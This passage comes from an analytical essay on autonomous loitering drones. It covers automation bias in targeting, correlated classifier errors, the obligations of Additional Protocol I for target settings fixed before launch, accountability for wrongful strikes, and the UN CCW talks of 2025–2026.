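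No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026, but several related studies provide relevant evidence. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, a target identification task with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were less prone than comparable members of the public to trust the algorithm too much or too little. Military education may explain this difference, but the study can't prove it, and answering a survey for course credit is very different from preparing an attack.

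Expertise seems to reduce over-reliance without removing it. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of over-reliance in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of scans rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers.

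A warning may not be enough either. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted images with help from a system that was wrong about one kind of image. On those images, people who had been warned made mistakes 32 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for people who had not. People working without the system made mistakes 4 percent of the time.

### What this means for staff who approve settings

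Unlike Holbrook's participants, an officer who approves a target list may have days to think and colleagues to ask. But the participants never learned which of their answers were wrong, and a unit whose drones attack without sending back video may not learn which of its strikes were mistakes. It could then keep trusting the settings even after many errors.

How the software presents the choice may also matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. If a drone's software arrived with "car", "truck" and "tank" already selected, and removing "car" required a written explanation, many units would probably leave it on. If the list started empty, staff would have to give a reason for adding each type.

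Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a while before they see the machine's advice. With drones, an officer could write down which target types the mission needs, and how harmful a wrong strike would be, before opening the maker's recommended settings. A second officer could do the same separately. Nobody appears to have tested this on real targeting staff, but it would take little effort. This procedure would not have saved the family in Kabul if both officers had started from the same false report.

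### Fewer mistakes, or the same mistake many times

Holbrook and colleagues, citing the roboticist Ronald Arkin, accept that AI could save lives where it outperforms people. A drone doesn't act out of self-preservation or revenge, and it can apply the same threshold at any hour, while tired people may judge their own mistakes badly. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, a study of people looking for undersea threats, found that fatigue made participants more confident in their false alarms. With automatic cues, their detection of real threats did not get worse as they tired, although the cues hadn't improved it when they were alert.

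People under stress can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

Critics can respond that a mistake in software or settings repeats in every drone that carries it. An average error rate can hide this problem. Suppose, for example, that 100 pilots each meet the same model of armoured ambulance, and each has a 5 percent chance of mistaking it for a troop carrier. On average, they will make five wrongful attacks. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of more than ten is about 1 percent.

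Suppose 100 drones with the same classifier and threshold each encounter such an ambulance. There is a 97 percent chance that the developers trained the classifier well enough for every drone to spare its ambulance, and a 3 percent chance that every drone attacks. The expected number of wrongful attacks is three, fewer than the pilots would make, but the actual number will be either zero or 100.

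Repetition can also help, because one correction fixes every drone. If somebody discovers the fault after five attacks and grounds the remaining drones, the average falls from three to 0.15. The machine's advantage then depends heavily on how quickly people discover a mistake, and they are least likely to hear about mistakes made by drones that attack without a link.

Human pilots don't err independently either, because they share training, briefings and rumours. In Kabul a team shared one false belief, and the F/A-18 inquiry blamed operators at two separate batteries. Still, if a hundred pilots look at a hundred ambulances, one of them may notice the red cross and tell the others, which a hundred copies of a program can't do unless someone has built in a way to report back.

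### What a fair comparison would measure

Neither side of this argument has a good comparison from combat. We can't calculate an error rate from the UN's figure of 580 deaths in 2025, because nobody has published how many civilians the pilots saw and left alone. For drones that choose their own targets, even the number of victims is unknown.

A fair test would compare a crew that plans a mission and watches it on video with a crew that chooses settings and launches a drone to search alone. Both crews would get the same intelligence, including some that is false, and the same time to prepare. Both would face the same realistic mix of vehicles and people, with targets as rare as they are on an ordinary road. The pilots should be as tired as pilots at the front, and the testers should jam their links some of the time. The test would prove little if either side had easier conditions, such as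 a well-rested pilot on a perfect link compared with a drone in fog.

Testers would then count how often each arrangement attacked someone it should have spared and how often it missed a real target. They would need separate counts for friendly troops, civilians and soldiers who are *hors de combat*, since a drone might do well with vehicles and badly with surrendering people. They would record deliberate attacks on civilians separately from mistakes. To catch repeated errors, they would also need to test several software versions and sets of settings, and publish the worst results alongside the average.

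Such a test would be large. If pilots wrongly attacked 2 percent of the protected people and vehicles they met, and drones 1 percent, testers would need roughly 2,300 separate encounters for each arrangement to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Most of the encounters would have to be staged on ranges with volunteers and dummy warheads, so participants would not feel the fear of real combat.

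Even then, halving the error rate wouldn't reduce the number of wrongful attacks if cheap drones let an army fly ten times as many missions.

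## What the law requires of settings made before launch

The laws of war regulate what people must find out, decide and do in each attack. They don't set an acceptable error rate for pilots or drones, so a drone's accuracy alone doesn't determine whether an attack is legal. The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine have joined it. The United States hasn't, but it accepts many of the same rules as custom, which is unwritten law that binds every state.

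The Protocol places several of its most important duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When a drone will choose its own target without a link, these people must finish planning and deciding before take-off, and the settings must implement their decisions.

### Target types and the rule on doubt

Under the Protocol, an object can become a lawful target through its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank qualifies by nature. A farmer's truck can qualify by use while soldiers use it to carry shells, but usually not after they unload it and give it back.

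The Protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they doubt whether that person is one. If they doubt whether the enemy is using a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, for military action, they must presume that the enemy is not. A bus or an aid lorry probably counts as normally civilian, but an unmarked truck near a front line is a harder case, since both armies and farmers drive such trucks. The Pentagon's law of war manual has included a similar presumption for people and objects since July 2023.

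The Protocol doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. Britain declared when it joined that the rule on people applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the available information. If 40 percent of the trucks in a zone are civilian, the doubt about the first one a drone finds seems substantial. But if a reconnaissance crew followed two trucks from an ammunition depot, and no other vehicle has used the track since dawn, the doubt may be small enough, even though the drone uses the same classifier and the same label. A headquarters therefore can't decide once for a whole front whether "truck" is a lawful target setting.

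Another rule affects the use of "infantry" as a target setting. The Protocol protects anyone whom attackers recognise, or in the circumstances should recognise, as *hors de combat*. The words "should recognise" fit better with a duty not to send an unmonitored weapon where soldiers are likely to be surrendering or wounded than with a defence that nobody was watching to recognise a surrender. If that defence worked, an army could reduce its enemies' protection by choosing weapons less able to detect surrender.

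The Protocol separately forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Kokhanovskyy described the 2024 test near Chasiv Yar as one in which everything found in the area would be dead. That comes close to what the Protocol forbids, but a prosecutor would need to know what the people who launched the drones had ordered.

### The threshold and the duty to verify

Planners must do "everything feasible" to verify that their targets are not civilian. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A confidence threshold can help because it screens out some wrong identifications, but even a well-tested threshold helps to verify only the label the system gives a target. A commander who sets the threshold at 0.95 has verified very little without knowing how often such scores were right in tests, or whether the test conditions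 resembled those on this stretch of front.

Planners must also choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm, as far as feasible. If a unit has a fibre-optic drone that can reach the track, it needs a good reason to send one that nobody can supervise. If the track is too far away for the cable and jamming blocks radio, the realistic alternatives may be artillery or no attack. The unit must use the equipment it has, which can mean waiting an hour for a reconnaissance drone, but it doesn't have to own the best equipment.

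Finding that verification isn't feasible doesn't give a planner permission to attack. The presumption in cases of doubt still applies, and there is more doubt when a target hasn't been checked.

### Area, time and the number of attacks

The Protocol bans indiscriminate attacks, including those that aren't directed at a specific military objective and those that use weapons that can't be directed at one or whose effects can't be limited as the law requires. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether "any truck in this zone for the next half hour" is a specific objective. A commander can argue that the objective is the enemy's supply column and that the zone and target type are just how the drone will find it. A critic can reply that the commander has specified a description and left it to the drone to determine whether anything lawful matches it.

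The commander's argument is quite good if somebody has located the column and the zone contains little else. It fails if the zone is a whole district and nobody has seen a column there, since the drone would be attacking trucks on the chance that they are military. If position error could carry the drone well outside the zone, the planners can't limit its effects to the area they checked.

The Protocol sets no maximum search time. A time limit still matters legally because the information used to verify the target ages during the search, and once it is out of date, the search becomes harder to defend the longer it continues. The number of drones also matters because each loitering munition can attack only once, and a unit that launches 20 has to justify 20 possible attacks.

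The rule of proportionality also forbids an attack that planners should expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. In a piloted strike on a truck, the crew can look at what is next to it, but a drone that selects the truck also selects where the warhead explodes.

Suppose a track runs for 1,800 metres through empty fields and for 200 metres past a market. Destroying a truck in the fields would endanger no bystanders, but destroying one beside the market would kill 20 shoppers. If the drone is equally likely to attack anywhere along the track, an attack would kill two people on average. A commander might accept two deaths in return for an ammunition truck, but any actual attack would kill either nobody or 20 people. The safer approach is to judge every place where the drone could strike, and to exclude the market from the zone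 or not launch.

Proportionality concerns civilians near a lawful target. It doesn't justify accepting attacks on civilian lorries in order to hit military ones, so a threshold that meets the break-even rule can still violate the rule on doubt.

### Calling off an attack that nobody can reach

People must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, that it has special protection or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Suppose a drone is already searching for trucks when an observer sees an aid convoy turn onto the track. The law requires someone to act on that information, but the observer can't send it to the drone.

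Defenders of autonomous drones can argue that the duty to call off an attack covers only what people are still able to do. A gunner can't call back a shell, and nobody concludes that shells are therefore illegal. This is a serious argument, but a shell is in the air for perhaps a minute and goes where the gunner aimed it. A loitering munition may search for 20 minutes or several hours before it selects a target.

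Engineers could put part of the duty into the software, for example by making the drone break off its attack when it detects a red cross. That works only for changes that somebody foresaw and the classifier can detect. It is also legally unclear whether anything has become "apparent" if the camera records a stretcher but the software has no label for one. Nothing has become apparent to a human being, but if the rule covered only what people knew, an army could comply by making sure that nobody found out.

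A better reading, given the Protocol's general duty to take constant care to spare civilians, is that whoever gives up the ability to cancel an attack must make up for it before launch with a more recent sighting, a shorter search and a narrower target list. They also must not launch when the situation is likely to change, such as during an evacuation. The Protocol doesn't state this explicitly, and an army could dispute it.

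The drone could instead stop searching whenever it loses contact. This would preserve human control, but a jammer could end every mission. An army could make the rule depend on the target, so that a drone that loses contact may keep searching for an air-defence radar but not for a truck.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft of 18 December 2025 by the UN group of government experts on autonomous weapons, would have states ensure that people can deactivate the weapons in time "and/or" that the weapons can destroy or disable themselves. Because of the "or", a timer alone could meet this requirement. But a timer that ends the search after half an hour would not protect a convoy that arrives in the fifth minute.

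### Whether a retrained classifier is a new weapon

Article 36 of the Protocol obliges states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. For a drone that selects targets, the reviewers mostly need to know which objects the classifier confuses with each other, which target types a crew can enable, how far the crew can lower the threshold and where the army intends to use the drone. Examining only the airframe and warhead would miss this information.

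The Protocol was finished long before weapons could be quickly updated, and it doesn't mention software. The December 2025 draft would have states review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. Adding "car" to the target list is clearly such a modification. It is less clear whether retraining the classifier on winter footage is one if the list and threshold stay the same.

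Retraining can change how the classifier handles every type of vehicle, including types the engineers weren't working on. Suppose an update raises overall accuracy from 90 to 92 percent, but the classifier now mistakes one ambulance in 20 for an armoured carrier, up from one in 200. The maker could still truthfully advertise the update as an improvement in overall accuracy. Determining whether an update is "significant" therefore requires testing it on the vehicles the drone is supposed to spare.

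A full legal review of every update would be unworkable for a maker that releases one every two weeks. Reviewers could instead approve a testing procedure, and review the drone again when results for protected vehicles get worse or the army wants to add a new target type. A crew that changes only the threshold hasn't created a new weapon, but the new setting may be outside the range that the reviewers examined. A unit that takes a drone approved for open country into a city may also be using it outside the conditions they examined.

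The December draft is stricter about software that changes itself. The software's mission parameters must not change significantly without human intervention, including through learning in real time. That would rule out a drone that adds a target type on its own in flight.

States disagree about how binding these measures should be. In *Box IV* (2026), the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked for changes that would make the draft's review and testing measures legal requirements. Turkey, which hasn't joined Protocol I, took nearly the opposite view on the last day of the experts' talks in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, it insisted that each state conduct reviews according to its own obligations and that the text not require states to share source code or training data. Without test results, other states would have to trust that a review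 happened and was done well.

### A drone hits an aid lorry

An invented case shows who might be responsible when the settings lead to a wrongful death. At 1.10 pm, a reconnaissance crew sees two army trucks enter a wood beside a track. A commander approves an attack on trucks along 2 kilometres of the track until 2.15. At 1.25 an aid organisation tells a military liaison office that a truck carrying food will use the same track, but the message never reaches the unit. The operator launches the drone at 1.40. At 2.02 it finds the aid truck, labels it "truck" with a score of 0.93, above the threshold, and kills the driver.

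The classifier was right, and the drone stayed inside its zone and its time limit.

The operator is unlikely to have committed a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians or at the vehicles of a humanitarian mission entitled to civilian protection. The operator entered the approved settings and believed that the trucks on the track were military. An honest mistake of fact, even a careless one, means the operator lacked the required intent. The answer would change if the operator had read the aid organisation's message and launched anyway. An operator who had added "truck" to a list approved only for tanks would have disobeyed orders, but would be guilty of this crime only if they also had the required intent.

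The commander's legal position depends on what he or she knew. Two army trucks had entered the wood less than an hour before the strike, which is some evidence of a military target there. But a commander who also knew that civilians used the track, and didn't ask the liaison office about aid deliveries, may have failed to take a feasible precaution. That would breach the Protocol, but carelessness alone is not normally a war crime. Military discipline or ordinary criminal law might still apply.

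Whether recklessness is enough for a war crime depends on which law applies. Protocol I treats "wilfully" attacking civilians as a grave breach, and the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the case of a general who had besieged Sarajevo, that "wilfully" includes recklessness. The ICC's statute usually requires people to intend a result or to know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events, which is harder to prove than recklessness.

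Repeated launches make the question harder. Suppose the commander knows that 40 percent of the trucks on the track are civilian and sends ten drones, each of which attacks one truck at random. The chance that all ten hit military trucks is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 percent, so the commander can be more than 99 percent sure of hitting at least one civilian truck, without knowing which one. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew this would happen in the ordinary course of events. The defence would answer that every drone was meant for a military truck. The prosecutor might do better to charge the commander with launching an indiscriminate or disproportionate attack, but would then have to prove that the commander knew how severe the civilian harm would be.

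A superior can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. This doctrine doesn't apply if the operator committed no crime, because the drone itself can't commit one.

The developers probably did nothing wrong here, because the software did what they had advertised. Their position would be worse if tests had shown that it ignored aid markings it was supposed to recognise, and they had kept this from the army. Whether the family could sue would then depend largely on national law, and many countries protect defence contractors from such claims. To convict an engineer of helping to commit a war crime, a prosecutor would have to prove that somebody else committed the crime and show what the engineer knew or intended.

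The state's responsibility doesn't depend on intent in the same way as an individual's guilt. Under the Protocol, a warring party is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations. If its officers failed to check with the liaison office when they should have, or the message was lost because of its own procedures, the state may owe the driver's family compensation even if no individual is guilty. But if everyone took all feasible precautions, there may have been no violation, though the state can still choose to pay.

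Critics of autonomous weapons call this an accountability gap. The Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the UN expert talks, told ThePrint that some states want new rules to bridge such gaps because existing law places obligations on states and individuals, not machines. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control over the weapon. Piloted strikes can leave a similar gap. The inspector general who reviewed the Kabul strike, which killed ten civilians, found no violation of law, but he could question people who had watched the video. In the lorry case, investigators would depend heavily on a saved copy of the settings and on finding out what happened to the message.

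Even a strong case may not reach an international court. Ukraine joined the International Criminal Court in January 2025 but declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes allegedly committed by its own nationals. Russia isn't a member, though the court can prosecute Russians for crimes in Ukraine if somebody arrests them.

### What Washington and Kyiv add

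Governments can set stricter rules for their own forces. The January 2023 edition of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. If a weapon can't complete its attacks within the time and area that commanders and operators intended, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A drone without a communications link can't get that input, so it must end the attack.

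The directive doesn't set a maximum area or duration. A drone that searches a whole province for six hours could comply if its commander intended this and the weapon passed its tests. The directive also doesn't require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must approve most weapons that select their own targets, once before formal development and again before the armed forces use them, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive these approvals for an urgent military need. The directive requires new testing after changes to how a system operates, including changes from machine learning, so it is clearer on retraining than Protocol I.

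The June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered an update by 3 September, so the wording may have changed since. This internal policy is also much easier to change than a treaty.

Ukraine's reported ban on fully autonomous targeting at the final stage of an attack is stricter on paper. Kyiv can exempt tests, such as those in Crimea, from its own policy, but Protocol I still applies to them. A drone strike on real soldiers during a trial counts as an attack, so the people who launch the drone have the same duties to verify the target and protect the wounded.

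Makers such as Kokhanovskyy understandably want the Ukrainian policy changed. If only one side obeys a rule, that side may lose soldiers and territory, and civilians in the towns it loses would suffer too. A promise of new international rules in a few years does little to help a country fighting off an invasion.

This argument is much stronger against a ban on the technology than against limits on its settings. Protocol I applies equally to the aggressor and the defender, and what counts as feasible under it already depends on military circumstances. A Ukrainian unit could send drones after tanks and air-defence radars in a well-watched zone without waiting for any treaty. It would have a much weaker case for adding "car" and "infantry", which may be the targets it most wants to hit.

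### Whether settings can express human judgement

Turkey defended pre-set targeting in September. It understood the UN text to permit "autonomous functions performed within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", and rejected any reading that would require constant direct control. A good argument for this position is that a commander with maps, a legal adviser and two hours may judge better than a pilot with three seconds of blurred video. Armies already rely on advance judgement whenever they fire a long-range missile. Settings also leave a record that others can check, unlike a pilot's instinct.

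But a long-range missile usually goes to a target that somebody chose, while a person who sets a target profile is judging a description. The two hours of careful thought also concerned the zone as it looked before launch, so nobody has considered a lorry that arrives later.

Russia wants to leave even more to each government. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate accepted that human control is important but wanted states to decide what form it takes, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with the law. They might do so if they make fewer mistakes than people, but a state that alone decides what counts as control can approve almost any setting.

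The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would ban all autonomous weapons that target people and any whose effects people can't sufficiently predict. It would limit the rest by target type, area, duration and scale. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow, which may be a lawful target when the planners see it but a protected civilian object again by the time the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to change status in that time.

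The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk of legal violations, including against soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire them. Its proposed ban would cover weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact" and any target profile that represents a person.

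Those words closely follow the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. The treaty is a good precedent in that most states joined it without waiting for Russia or the United States. But in 2025 Finland, Poland, the Baltic states and Ukraine all moved to leave it because they feared Russia or were already fighting it, and a ban on targeting people could lose the same countries in the same way.

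Military planners can also object that a commander who can't use an autonomous drone against soldiers may shell their trench instead, putting anyone nearby in more danger. Whether the ban would save lives depends on what replaces the drone. The ICRC's argument is much stronger than the planners' if the replacement is a piloted drone on a cable, but the answer is less clear if it is a minefield or an artillery barrage.

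Campaigners against these weapons argue that no target profile of a human being is acceptable, however accurate the classifier, because it reduces a person to data and lets a machine kill without anyone considering that person's life. Sceptics reply that shells also kill people whose lives nobody has considered, and that a wounded soldier would rather face a machine that can recognise wounds. No test of a drone can settle this disagreement, because it is about whether the way a person is killed can be wrong in itself. But nobody has yet shown that a drone can reliably recognise surrender, so for now the campaigners' principle and the ICRC's concern about violations both support a rule against target profiles of people.

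### The UN text and the vote in November

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The treaty's expert group agreed in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

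The December 2025 draft was more detailed. To keep a weapon's effects under control, states would limit its target types, where and how long it operates, and how many attacks it may make by itself. They would also restrict it to a defined perimeter and to "military objects", a looser phrase than the ICRC's "military objectives by nature". The draft doesn't mention confidence thresholds, so a state could follow all of its limits and still set a threshold low enough to accept a tractor as a tank.

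Several limits were dropped or weakened during 2026. By July the draft had lost the restriction to military objects. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that on 3 September the chair removed a paragraph on the manufacture of weapons that can't comply with the law. He also said some of the remaining language on human control was essentially that of the 2023 report, so a general call to limit target types, duration and scope probably survived. The group adopted its final report the next day. Austria later complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) considered the result a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

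Just before the group adopted its definition of an autonomous weapon, the chair put on record that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people set only a category of targets and the weapon determines which objects in that category to attack. He contrasted this with attackers identifying a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation. A drone that may attack any truck in a zone is therefore an autonomous weapon under this definition, even if someone chose the zone carefully. EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, subtitled its analysis of the definition "Consensus Without Agreement?", and Turkey had already called the wording merely descriptive.

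The next decision fell to the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. A Peruvian ambassador had proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

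The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions" as well, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. They left open whether it will be legally binding, Farge (2026) reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. The United States and Israel had also opposed binding rules. The conference's Swiss president called the deal a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

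Some observers and former officers now want states to consider negotiating outside the CCW, as the supporters of the mine ban did in the 1990s. Governments that want binding limits on target types, areas and search times could then agree on them without Russia's or America's consent, but the treaty would not bind either country unless it joined.
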